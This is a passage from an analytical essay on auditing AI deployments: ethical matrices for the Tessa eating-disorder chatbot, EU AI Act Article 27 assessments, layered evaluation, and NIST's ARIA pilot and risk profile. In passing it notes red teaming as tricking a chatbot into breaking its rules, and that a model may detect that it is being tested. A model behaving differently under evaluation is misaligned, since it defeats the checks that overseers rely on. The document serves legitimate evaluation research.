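Visitors with eating disorders have their own row because bad advice could deepen their illness or trigger a relapse. That risk is one of the two red cells, and the other is damage to NEDA's reputation. If Tessa failed in public, people would look elsewhere for advice and NEDA would fail at its main task. Practitioners would lose a resource for their patients, and X2AI would probably lose a customer. The auditors rate both of these harms as moderate. They also include the benefits so that NEDA can check whether Tessa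 works at least as well as the helpline it replaced.

To test for harmful advice, the auditors then propose red teaming, in which people would deliberately try to trick Tessa into breaking its own rules. To test for helpful advice, they propose a benchmark, a set of questions about eating disorders with correct answers, which NEDA would update and rerun regularly. Tessa would have to meet a set limit on each test before going live and while in service. The auditors propose no separate test for the second red cell, presumably because NEDA's reputation depends mostly on the first.

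The auditors acknowledge that both red teaming and benchmarks have weaknesses. A red team is limited by its members' imagination, and they have no standard for judging when they have done enough. A model may have seen the benchmark's answers in training, or may detect that it is being tested.

Sample size matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that Tessa gave dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. A team that read 300 ordinary conversations would have about a 74 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. It would need about 3,000 clean conversations to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. If Tessa had as many users a year as the helpline had in 2022, and each had one conversation, about 70 people a year would get dangerous advice. A red team would probably find the fault sooner because it tries to provoke failures, but its success rate wouldn't show how often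 ordinary visitors run into the problem.

The auditors say NEDA could have avoided the failure by auditing Tessa this way. They may well be right, but they drew up the matrix about a year later, when everybody already knew what had gone wrong. They also call it a thought experiment. They imagined the stakeholders and concerns, and say a real matrix would require interviewing representatives of each group.

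Interviews might have changed the table a lot. It has no row for the five people NEDA laid off, although ORCAA counts anybody affected as a stakeholder, and it lists the saving on their wages only as a benefit to NEDA. These five had answered the calls, so of all the people an auditor could have interviewed, they probably knew the most about what people in crisis ask and how they respond to advice about food.

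### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some deployers to follow a similar procedure. Under Article 27, they must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. High-risk systems include those for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets a loan.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page sets out the six parts of the assessment. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will use it. It then lists the categories of people and groups "likely to be affected by its use in the specific context", and the specific risks of harm to them. The last two parts cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

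This is close to ORCAA's order of work. The description sets the use, the categories of people supply the rows, and the risks fill the cells. But "likely to be affected" is narrower than ORCAA's rule, so a deployer could leave out people whom the system harms only rarely. Consultation is also optional. The Act's Recital 96, part of the explanatory text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces alongside the article, only suggests involving representatives of the affected groups. A deployer could probably comply with a matrix like Tessa's, written without consulting the people affected.

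Article 27 doesn't prescribe a scale for rating the risks. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes one that the European Commission offers to EU-funded AI researchers. It has four levels for the likelihood and severity of harm to each right, with no numeric scores or averaging across rights. Mepham and ORCAA also don't let good cells offset bad ones.

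The obligation was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July moved it to 2 December 2027, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept the list of affected people. In Article 27 it changed only the paragraphs on reusing data protection assessments and on an official questionnaire. The Commission published a draft of that questionnaire on 16 November 2026. The draft follows the structure of Article 27 and is open for public comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers will have to use the final version and send their results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

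Only three classes of deployer must carry out the Article 27 assessment: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Cyber Security 360's *DPIA, LIA e FRIA*, an Italian guide to the paperwork, says the obligation is widely misunderstood to be broader. Hiring software is high-risk under Annex III, but an ordinary private employer that uses it owes no assessment. The law therefore mostly doesn't require one for hiring, the use for which ORCAA's method has its best worked example.

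At least one corporate form also starts from a particular deployment. Microsoft's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) Template* is for deployers of AI agents under Article 27, and is not the form that Johnson and Heidari's students used. Deployers first enter their organisation and the Annex III category, which settles part of the context before anyone considers who might be harmed.

### What it would cost

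The number of cells is the number of uses times the number of parties times the number of concerns. For a rough idea of the work, assume that every use has five parties and four concerns, like Tessa. Assume also three interviews per party and two months per audit, which is about what ORCAA needed for HireVue. The numbers of uses below are invented:

| | Uses | Cells | Interviews | Years of work for one audit team |
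|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 1 | 20 | 15 | 0.2 |
| A large company's AI tools | 40 | 800 | 600 | 6.7 |
| A popular general-purpose model | 5,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 833 |
| The riskiest 1 per cent of that model's uses | 50 | 1,000 | 750 | 8.3 |

No developer will pay for 833 years of auditing. Eight years is feasible, and if 50 deployers each audit their own use, each has 15 interviews and two months of work. The per-use view therefore depends heavily on the triage and on deployers sharing the work.

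Reusing old audits would help less. Suppose nine in ten of the 5,000 uses were so similar to an audited one that checking them took a fifth of the usual work. The total would fall to 28 per cent of the original, or about 233 years.

Splitting groups adds work, because ORCAA derives the table's columns (concerns) from its rows (stakeholder groups). If each of Tessa's five groups split in two, and the new subgroups brought four new concerns between them, the table would grow from 20 cells to 80. Interviews would only double, to 30, but they would probably still take more time than the table. Filling in a cell may take a few minutes, while finding a person with an eating disorder who is willing to talk to an auditor takes much longer.

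The paperwork for a single use can be heavy. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines a data protection assessment with the one under Article 27, runs to 64 pages for one project. Cyber Security 360 counts up to three separate assessments for one use of AI on personal data, and warns that three departments may each describe the same process differently. It recommends describing the process once, before anybody assesses it. ORCAA sells audits of individual uses, so it has a commercial interest in this approach. Its argument may still be sound, but independent cost figures would be useful.

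### Ranking uses that nobody has listed

Starting with the highest-stakes uses requires knowing what all the uses are and roughly how bad each could be. But ORCAA normally learns how bad a harm could be by filling in the matrix, so the advice looks circular.

The circularity is easy to avoid in ordinary cases, since a rough ranking takes far less information than a matrix. Knowing that a system helps decide who gets a loan is enough to rank it. Legislators have already produced a ranking of this kind in Annex III. Organisations can also use their own records. In National Law Review's *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), two lawyers advise employers to begin with the register of personal data processing they keep under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. For each activity already listed there, such as recruitment or performance reviews, the employer asks whether AI is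 involved and, if so, what it does.

The register covers only the uses that an organisation knows about. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot on her own initiative, the register won't show it, and the employer will wrongly conclude that recruitment doesn't involve AI. The register also leaves out systems that handle no personal data, which can threaten people's rights too, according to Cyber Security 360. A model's developer can identify even fewer uses this way, because its customers record their uses in their own registers.

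Official lists also have gaps. Nothing in Legal 500's summary of Annex III clearly fits a charity's wellness chatbot, so an auditor who ranked uses by that list might have put Tessa near the bottom. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights is more worried about listed systems that the Act exempts, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, and FRA (2025) urges regulators to apply this exemption narrowly. Triage is good enough for choosing where to begin, but it gives an auditor very little idea of what is missing.

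### Deployers that never do an audit

NEDA, one of the largest American organisations for people with eating disorders, had five paid employees on its helpline. An audit with 15 interviews would have been a serious expense for a charity trying to save money. A letting agent with three employees is unlikely even to consider one.

Vendors could do much of this work instead. HireVue had its ready-made assessments audited for early-career hiring, and many employers use them in much the same way. X2AI could have commissioned a matrix for a chatbot that advises people with eating disorders and given it to every charity that bought the chatbot. Article 27 lets a deployer rely on the provider's existing assessment in similar cases. The European Parliament and Council also require anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information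 and help the supplier will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

A vendor's matrix would still miss whatever is particular to the deployer, such as NEDA's decision to close its helpline. If a clinic offered the same chatbot alongside its nurses, its matrix would have different rows, and a wrong answer would be less dangerous because a patient could ask a nurse.

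The law also exempts the original provider from handing over documentation to a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, if the provider has clearly ruled that out. This is fair to the provider, but a lender who ignores the terms and builds a credit-scoring tool on a general chatbot may get no help with the assessment, and seems unlikely to do a careful one alone. So although vendors' audits work well for packaged products, they are a poor solution for tools that people improvise.

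### Harms that add up across uses

Some harms are too small to worry an auditor in any one use, but serious when many uses affect the same people. Suppose a landlord, an employer and a lender all screen applicants with the same model. In each case, 80 per cent of one ethnic group passes and 68 per cent of another. The adverse impact ratio is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85, which is above the redline of 0.8, so each can report an acceptable result.

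Someone moving to a new city may need a flat, a job and a loan. If the three decisions are independent, about 51 per cent of the first group (0.80³) get all three, compared with about 31 per cent of the second (0.68³). The ratio is now 0.61, well below the redline.

Decisions by the same model probably aren't independent. In the extreme case, it rejects the same people every time. The ratio then stays at 0.85, but the landlord, the employer and the lender all reject the same 32 per cent of the second group, compared with about 3 per cent if the decisions were independent. Either way, each of them sees only its own decisions.

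Jobs are another example. Suppose 1,000 charities each replaced five helpline workers with a chatbot. Even if each charity's matrix had a row for those workers, it would show only five lost jobs, which is bad but may be bearable if other helplines are hiring. No charity's matrix would show that 5,000 people with the same skills were looking for work at once and that the other helplines had closed.

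A defender of per-use audits can answer that regulators could combine the results. Under Article 27, regulators will receive deployers' completed questionnaires, and they could check whether the same groups are repeatedly listed as at risk. An auditor could also ask each deployer what other decisions the model makes about the same people.

I doubt that this answer goes far enough.

Article 27 doesn't require regulators to compare the forms, most private employers and landlords won't have to file one, and a deployer whose ratio is 0.85 may see nothing to report. The deployer also usually can't tell what other decisions about its applicants are made using the model. Finding harms of this kind requires following the affected people from one use to the next, which an audit of a single use isn't designed to do.

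### An assistant that takes any request

Unlike Tessa, a general assistant has no single use for the auditor to specify. It can discuss a rash, a tenancy agreement and a birthday poem in the same afternoon.

O'Neil proposes treating each dangerous kind of request as a separate use. This fits how people use an assistant, since they usually want one thing at a time. But the auditor has to decide how broadly to define each use, and that affects which groups get a row in the matrix. An auditor could easily overlook people with eating disorders among patients in general in a matrix for "health questions", but is unlikely to miss them in one for "advice on losing weight". Defining uses narrowly therefore helps the auditor identify more of the people at risk, but it requires many more matrices, and each takes another two months.

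According to answers from a chatbot run by New York City's government, landlords could turn away people who pay with rental assistance, and employers could keep some of their staff's tips. Both practices are illegal, as the auditors note in MIT Sloan Management Review. The tenants and workers who stood to lose might never have used the chatbot. An auditor who defined the use as "answering questions about city rules" might have listed only the city and the people asking as stakeholders. Dividing that use into questions about housing, wages and so on would quickly add the tenants and workers to the list.

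Under European law, the duty to assess a system's impact also depends on its specific use. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover systems that can significantly affect people in the use cases that the AI Act lists, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. A council that buys an assistant for drafting letters would probably not have to do an assessment under Article 27. If an official then starts using it to help decide who receives a benefit, the council probably would. Article 27 requires deployers to update an assessment when the details change, but this council has no assessment to update, and it may not know about the new use.

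## Assessment by layer or by domain

Some facts about the council's drafting assistant, such as how often it misstates the rules on housing benefit, don't depend on what officials do with it. The model's developer could measure that error rate once and tell every customer. The council would then only have to find out what its own staff do with the answers, and a government department could watch for effects too spread out for any one council to notice.

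Several groups of researchers propose dividing the work in this way. Layered evaluation splits an assessment into levels, such as the model alone, people using it, and society at large. Suppose a model gets 2 per cent of questions about medicine doses wrong. In a hospital where pharmacists check the answers, staff might act on one wrong answer in 20, while people using a consumer app might act on half of them. Per 1,000 questions, that is one wrong dose in the hospital and ten through the app. Layering is attractive because the developer can measure the 2 per cent without knowing about either product, even though the effects of the errors depend on how the model is used. The 2 per cent will itself vary a little, because patients and pharmacists word their questions differently.

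### A fake explosion at the Pentagon

In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses the picture as an example of misinformation and proposes that evaluators study harms like this at three layers.

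At the capability layer, evaluators test the AI system by itself. If it writes text, they can check its claims against Wikipedia or a database of facts. Pictures are harder to check this way, so evaluators may instead measure how closely they resemble real photographs. Critics say the automatic scores for this resemblance match human judgement poorly. A false output isn't necessarily harmful, either. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a video of a cat scuba diving, which hardly anybody would believe.

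At the human interaction layer, evaluators study people who use the system or see what it produces. They could show the Pentagon picture to volunteers, ask whether they believe it, and see how the answer changes with the source or with a warning label. There is evidence that labeling some content as fake makes people more inclined to believe unlabeled content, an effect that testing the model alone could not reveal.

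The systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. For the Pentagon picture, this includes the fall in share prices and any lasting loss of trust in the news. Weidinger and colleagues suggest tracking trust across whole populations and measuring how much false synthetic content is circulating. They think evaluators can measure harms to society only after release, though forecasts can give some warning.

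Affected people therefore first appear at the human interaction layer, as volunteers in a study. An investor who sold shares during the dip without seeing the picture appears only at the systemic layer, as part of a market index. An ethical matrix has a row for investors only if somebody thinks of them, but in a layered assessment the fall in prices would be visible even if nobody had. A drawback of the layered assessment is that nobody interviews these investors.

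Some tests at the capability layer still depend on a short list of affected groups, chosen by whoever wrote the test. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of "representation harms", which include stereotypes and abuse directed at particular groups. About 17 per cent of these dealt with gender and occupation, for example whether a model assumes that nurses are women. Several tests for discrimination covered only binary gender or skin colour, and left out disability, age, religion, nationality and social class.

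The systemic layer is most useful for harms that audits of single uses miss. A government survey that asked people about flats, jobs and loans could show that one ethnic group was losing out on all three, without identifying which products had caused it.

### What one auditor tells the next

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, also propose three layers, but divide them by what the auditor inspects: the company that develops the model, the model itself, or a product that somebody builds on it. They want independent auditors for all three, though not necessarily the same ones, since checking a company's management takes different skills from testing a model. Each audit produces something that the others need:

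| | What the auditor examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer's risk management, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what | The model's intended and forbidden uses |
| Model audit | The training data, and the model's performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness | A report on the model's known limitations |
| Application audit | Whether a product is legal and fits the model's intended uses, and how it affects users, other groups and the environment | Logs of the product's effects, which the developer can use to revise the model |

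The auditor of the property firm that screens tenants would learn from the governance audit whether the developer allows this use. If it does, the model audit might show that the model misreads letters in non-standard English, and the firm's auditor would check what the firm has done about it. After launch, the firm would send its logs to the developer, and the next governance audit would check that the developer has some way of acting on them.

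The model audit is the hardest of the three to design because the auditor has no particular use to assess. Mökander and colleagues suggest two approaches. Auditors can examine features that don't depend on the use, such as whether the training data is complete and consistent. They can also test the model on many potential uses and combine the results, trying different weights. The second approach resembles the average over uses that turned the tenants' red cell green. Combining test scores is less dangerous than combining harms to people, but a good total can still hide a weakness that matters a great deal in one use. For example, the TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions on 38 topics, including healthcare and politics, but Mökander and colleagues warn that a model with a high score on it may still be untruthful in a specialised field.

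They don't expect a model audit to settle whether a model discriminates unfairly, because what counts as unjust discrimination varies between settings and countries. A model audit can expose some of the causes, such as biased training data, but they leave the question itself to application audits. So the applicants for a flat are listed as stakeholders only when somebody audits the screening tool, and the developer's auditors never have to list them.

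This division of labour is sensible as long as the application audit happens. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for every developer of large language models, but recommend using application audits "more selectively". Somebody then has to choose which applications to audit, which is the same triage that O'Neil's approach requires.

The best argument for auditing upstream is that one correction can help people across every product that uses the system. Mökander and colleagues describe a study of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved it after the results came out. Nobody had to find out which products used the software or whom they had misclassified. But the researchers had to choose to compare people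 by skin colour and gender, so they needed a rough idea of who might be at risk.

### A shared layer for clinics

One can also group a model's uses by field, rather than separate the model from its uses. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) compares a general-purpose model to the foundation of a building. The "surface" is a product in a particular setting, such as a chatbot that answers one hospital's patients. Between the foundation and the surface, the paper proposes a "subfloor" of resources that a whole field can share, including data, tests, rules and adapted versions of the model. Non-profits, unions or local governments would run the subfloor, partly because Suresh and colleagues think affected communities can have little influence over the foundation.

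One of their cases is software that listens to a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the doctor's notes. It has to understand many accents and dialects without making medical errors or repeating stereotypes, and patients have to be able to refuse it. The developer of a general-purpose model is too removed from consultations to handle all these requirements. A single clinic is close enough, but it may have very few recordings of the less common dialects, and hundreds of clinics would repeat each other's work.

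In the subfloor, patient organisations pool their recordings and their knowledge of risks. An organisation in a mostly Black community could contribute recordings of African American Language and identify maternal health as a major risk, with Black midwives helping to decide what to test. An organisation for Asian American immigrants could contribute other accents and idioms, and identify mental health as a risk. Together they would adapt one speech-recognition model and test it for both sets of problems. Each clinic would then decide whether to use the software and, if it did, add tests for its own patients.

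Limiting an assessment to one domain makes the list of stakeholders much shorter. For healthcare, Suresh and colleagues suggest medical practitioners, researchers on health equity, policy makers, patient organisations and communities that the health system already treats badly. The concerns also become specific enough to test. For example, a tester can measure whether a model replicates known biases in how clinicians assess pain, as Suresh and colleagues say it should not, but cannot measure whether it is "good for humanity".

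A merged matrix also works better within a domain. The merged table for tenants, rashes and a shop's website was mostly blank, but one for transcribing consultations, summarising records and writing to patients would be mostly filled, because all three uses involve the same patients and clinicians. The colours would still differ between uses, but the auditors could interview each group once about all three.

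Auditing shared problems once could save a lot of work. If 200 clinics each audited their own transcription software with 15 interviews, they would do 3,000 interviews in total. If one shared audit used 60 interviews to cover the problems they have in common, and each clinic did three more about its own patients, the total would be 660.

The case is hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues based it on real organisations and discussed it with an expert in the field. The list would probably depend on which communities have an organisation to speak for them, just as ORCAA's audit of HireVue depended on Jopwell and re:work. A patient whose dialect has no such organisation could be left out. Suresh and colleagues would include as many communities as are relevant to the subfloor's constituency, but somebody has to decide who belongs to that constituency.

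Domains also overlap. Suppose the software mishears a patient and records her as a smoker. Her doctor might correct this at the next visit, but a life insurer that had already seen the record could charge her more, since tobacco use is a factor that Colorado's regulators proposed to accept as legitimate. A subfloor for clinics would mainly cover her treatment, and one for insurers might let them accept her medical record without checking it. A general assistant crosses these boundaries even more easily. For example, a tenant with asthma might ask it about mould in her bedroom, which is a question about both health and housing.

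Defenders of assessment by domain can reply that the important overlaps are few and fairly easy to predict, and that the organisations on either side could test those together. That seems right for healthcare and insurance. Testing every overlap would be harder, since 20 domains make 190 possible pairs, but it wouldn't be necessary. A more serious difficulty is that some uses have no obvious domain. The chatbot Tessa gave advice on eating disorders, but a charity ran it, and a subfloor built by hospitals and patient groups might never have reached that charity.

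In the journalism case, the subfloor would instead help writers bargain with developers. News organisations and writers object to developers training models on their work without payment, but one reporter has very little power over a developer. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a union such as the NewsGuild could bring the copyright claims together and negotiate a licence. Like the data labellers' pay, this issue doesn't depend on how the model is used. Grouping people by domain can therefore give them leverage over the foundation as well as identify them as stakeholders.

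### How many evaluations involve people

Layered evaluation can replace a complete list of stakeholders only if someone carries out the evaluations at the upper layers. The published record suggests this rarely happens.

Weidinger and colleagues collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They found that most tested capability and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters of the evaluations covered text. Only four covered audio, and none covered video, although people tend to find false claims more believable in video than in writing.

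Many of the same researchers then did a more systematic search for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They looked through academic databases, the websites of AI policy organisations and the technical documents for major models, and found more than 200 evaluations published in English between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Again, most examined an AI system's output in isolation, which Rauh and colleagues call the "context gap".

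CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* reports that 85.6 per cent of evaluations concern capability, 9.1 per cent systemic impact and 5.3 per cent human interaction. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, is a secondary source here, so these figures may not be accurate to the decimal place, but the proportions agree with what Rauh and colleagues describe.

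AI researchers don't often study people. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites an estimate that about 9 per cent of papers at two leading AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, involved human data between 2021 and 2023. It also criticises existing tests for assuming that every user has the same experience. An evaluator who assumes this is in effect listing all users as a single stakeholder.

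There are good practical reasons for the imbalance. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model in hours, whereas a study of human interaction needs participants, ethical safeguards and time, and a small study will miss small effects. Counting evaluations also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a quick benchmark counts as much as a year-long hospital study. Weidinger and colleagues add that companies seldom publish the user tests they do run, so the true number of such tests is probably higher. But unpublished tests don't help much in a scheme that depends on sharing results between layers.

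All these counts stop in 2023, before most organisations had much experience with chatbots, so they don't show whether evaluators have since caught up. The best recent evidence on what evaluators learn by adding people comes from a small pilot in the United States.

### NIST tests a meal planner

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot of a programme of the same name run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST set three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal, and planning a trip.

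These tasks are deliberately harmless. In the testers' instructions, published with the results (NIST, 2025), a plot spoiler stands in for private or dangerous information. A recipe that ignores somebody's diet stands in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and bad travel advice stands in for confidently stated falsehoods. This is one way to cope with open-ended uses. An official explains in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that the team chose impacts that could occur in many sectors, and that agencies will later be able to adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

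NIST tested the applications at three levels: model testing, in which they answered a fixed set of prompts; red teaming; and field testing, in which people used them normally in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions". Annotators then read 508 dialogues and judged, among other things, whether the application had wrongly revealed or withheld information. In the calibrated judgements, they found 49 violations and 218 dialogues without one, a rate of 18 per cent. Some of the testers were trying to cause violations, so this rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

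NIST also combined the annotators' labels and the testers' opinions into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published three examples:

| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing scores across columns, because each column is a different application with a different task. But the level with the highest risk score differs from column to column. The trip planner did worst under attack, the TV guide did worst with ordinary users, and the meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts. A developer that relied only on model testing would have given the trip planner a quarter of the risk score it got from red teaming. In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three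 levels' scores, so a good result at one level doesn't offset a bad one at another.

Some of the differences come from how NIST calculated the scores. In red teaming and field testing, the human testers' opinions count for half the score, while model testing uses only the annotators' labels. For the TV guide in field testing, the annotators' labels gave 3.58 and the users' opinions gave 5.00. NIST also used very few fixed prompts, only eight for the meal planner. The three examples show that the levels can disagree, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

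Even when only the model is tested, a list of people can enter through the prompts. The meal planner had to suggest hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, somebody with a nut allergy and somebody with coeliac disease. The trip planner had to allow for a friend in a wheelchair. Somebody at NIST must have thought of these people. The prompts mention nobody with diabetes and nobody who eats halal food, so model testing couldn't show whether the meal planner failed them. Field testers could bring their own dietary needs, including ones the prompt writers had overlooked.

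But the field testers answered only for themselves. NIST's questionnaire covers whether the application gave them information that conflicted with their own dietary restrictions. If a tester cooks the meal for a guest with an allergy, that guest is an affected third party, but NIST does not survey her. The pilot also had no equivalent of the systemic layer, though NIST has said that the programme may expand to effects such as those on the workforce, depending on resources.

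### Naming uses at the upper layers

NIST could run field tests because it had given each application a task. When a model has no set task, Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to identify the applications, user groups and institutions in which to test it. They recommend inventing hypothetical uses, starting with the riskiest, and working through the steps a user would take in each, but say that this can't replace evaluating real uses. *Critical human-AI use scenarios and interaction modes for societal impact evaluations* likewise sets out scenarios for evaluators to study. Assessing the upper layers therefore still requires a list of uses, and evaluators again face O'Neil's problem of ranking uses that nobody has fully listed.

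Defenders have a better answer for some kinds of harm. Psychologists can study how readily people trust a confident wrong answer without deciding whether the question is about a rash or a tenancy agreement. Weidinger and colleagues think experiments of this kind suit general-purpose systems for this reason. But the findings may not hold outside the laboratory, and the participants are often white, educated and from rich democracies. Tests with the users of one product are more realistic, but their results often don't apply to other products.

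At the systemic layer, evaluators can sometimes do without a list of uses. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study that compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, in places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. Evaluators could see a decline in the site's records even if nobody had listed the people who answer questions there as stakeholders. Still, somebody had to choose Stack Overflow, and a figure for a whole population can hide serious harm to a small group. Such evidence also arrives after the model's release, too late to guide how the developer builds it.

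The scheme that Weidinger and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind (2023) gives model developers most of the responsibility for assessing capability, application developers most of it for human interaction, and outside bodies such as governments most of it for systemic impact. This division matches what each group knows. But model developers, who have the most money and technical staff, get the capability layer, where no affected people appear, while a letting agent with three employees that builds its own screening tool gets the human interaction layer, where affected people first appear. The scheme also gives everyone some responsibility for every layer. That would help if model developers paid for studies of their customers' products, but the scheme doesn't oblige them to.

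Supporters can fairly say that the field is young. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, and concludes that evaluators need to measure real-world performance, keep refining their measures, and have institutions that support the work. On this view, the low counts show how much work remains, not that the layers are a bad idea.

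The comparison with medicines is only partly reassuring. A company testing a drug names the condition it is meant to treat and recruits people who have it, so the trial covers a fixed use. Doctors also prescribe drugs for other conditions, and nobody lists those patients in advance. Regulators learn about them partly from reports of side effects, which are possible because patients usually know which drugs they have taken. A rejected tenant may not know that a model was involved, and so would not know to report it.

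## Lists of harms in place of lists of people

Before releasing a model, the developer can find out that it sometimes outputs made-up facts or handles some dialects worse than others. Either fault could hurt people in hundreds of different uses. A harm taxonomy builds on this by listing kinds of harm meant to apply across uses, without naming the people harmed.

In the matrix notation, a taxonomy replaces C(u), the concerns for one use, with a single list C, written once for all uses. The parties S(u) and the ratings r(s, c, u) still depend on the use. Defenders of taxonomies can accept this and still hold that a developer can do much of the assessment with the list of concerns alone.

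### NIST's twelve risks

NIST, the agency behind the meal-planner tests, published a list of this kind in July 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It had published the general framework in January 2023. The profile is voluntary and applies to every sector. It covers only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and for which there was already some evidence.

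Each of the twelve risks has a definition of a sentence or two and a longer description. The table shows which affected parties appear in each:

| Risk | What it covers, in short | Affected parties in the definition | Added in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None | None |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated | Users | Doctors and, by implication, patients |
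| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm or crime | The public | Users in distress |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data | None | People whose details a model leaks or infers |
| Environmental impacts | Effects of heavy computing | Ecosystems | None |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance, overly uniform output | Sub-groups, by language among other things | Women, racial minorities, people with disabilities, speakers of some dialects |
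| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, undue distrust, emotional entanglement | The person using the system | Experts who avoid AI, and people who miss its benefits as a result |
| Information integrity | Misleading content, disinformation campaigns | None | Unspecified target groups, people whom fraudsters impersonate |
| Information security | Easier hacking, attacks on AI systems | None | None |
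| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | None | People whose likeness or voice a model imitates |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults without consent | The children and adults shown | Women and sexual minorities |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted components | Downstream users | None |

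Seven of the definitions mention an affected party, though often only as "users" or the public. The descriptions of bias, sexual imagery and dangerous content come closest to identifying groups that ORCAA might give their own row. In the weapons entry, NIST describes the people who might misuse a model but not their potential victims.

The entries also differ in kind. Some describe what happens to somebody, such as a loss of privacy, and others describe something the model does, such as confabulation, or how a company bought its components. An auditor can ask directly how confabulation affects a hospital patient, but has to work out what could go wrong because of badly vetted components before asking how they affect the same patient.

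NIST sorts risks by the stage of a system's life at which they arise, and by their scope, source and time scale. The scope can be a single model or system, one use case, or an "ecosystem" that extends beyond any one organisation, as with effects on the labour market. The source may be the model's design or training, its inputs or outputs, or people who misuse the system deliberately or trust it too much. The harm can be immediate, as when a fake sexual image distresses its victim, or it may take years, as when disinformation erodes trust in public institutions.

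NIST says that a risk's place along these dimensions varies with the model, the system and the use case. Confabulation, for instance, begins in the way a model generates text, but the harm occurs in a particular use, such as when a doctor acts on a false summary of a patient's records.

### Two hundred actions and one list of people

The twelve risks are followed by 212 suggested actions, divided among four functions. Govern (58 actions) covers policies and responsibilities, Map (39) covers a system's context, Measure (72) covers testing, and Manage (43) covers what an organisation does about the risks it has found. Each action has a code and one or more tags for the risks it addresses, so a developer worried about confabulation can look up the actions with that tag. These include setting a minimum level of performance that a model must reach before release (Govern), checking the sources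 the model cites (Measure), and continuing to monitor the model in use (Manage).

But none of the 39 Map actions has the confabulation tag, although some concern accuracy. A developer who worked through the tagged actions would test the model thoroughly without describing who might believe its mistakes.

NIST tells organisations to identify the classes of people, groups or ecosystems that generative AI might affect in only one action, MS-2.11-003. It comes under Measure, in the subcategory for fairness and bias, and its only tags are environmental impacts and harmful bias. NIST recommends doing this "through direct engagement with potentially impacted communities", so an organisation needs some idea of whom it might affect before it can ask them. Other actions involve affected people but don't amount to a list of stakeholders. For example, NIST recommends that organisations consult "stakeholder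 communities" about unacceptable uses and record who suffered in each incident.

### Context first or risks first

The general framework starts instead from a system's context of use. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out the framework's four functions, most organisations start with Map once their policies are in place. They document the system's purposes, its deployment settings, "the specific set or types of users", and its possible effects on individuals, communities and society. They also specify the scope of its application and estimate the likelihood and size of each effect from the expected use. Then they measure the risks listed under Map. NIST warns that risk management is difficult without knowledge of the context.

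This is close to ORCAA's order of work. The profile partly reverses it, because NIST has already listed the risks and each organisation has to supply the context. The profile has no action for Map 3.3, the subcategory on specifying the scope of application. NIST says its working group concentrated on governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents. It may add the missing subcategories later.

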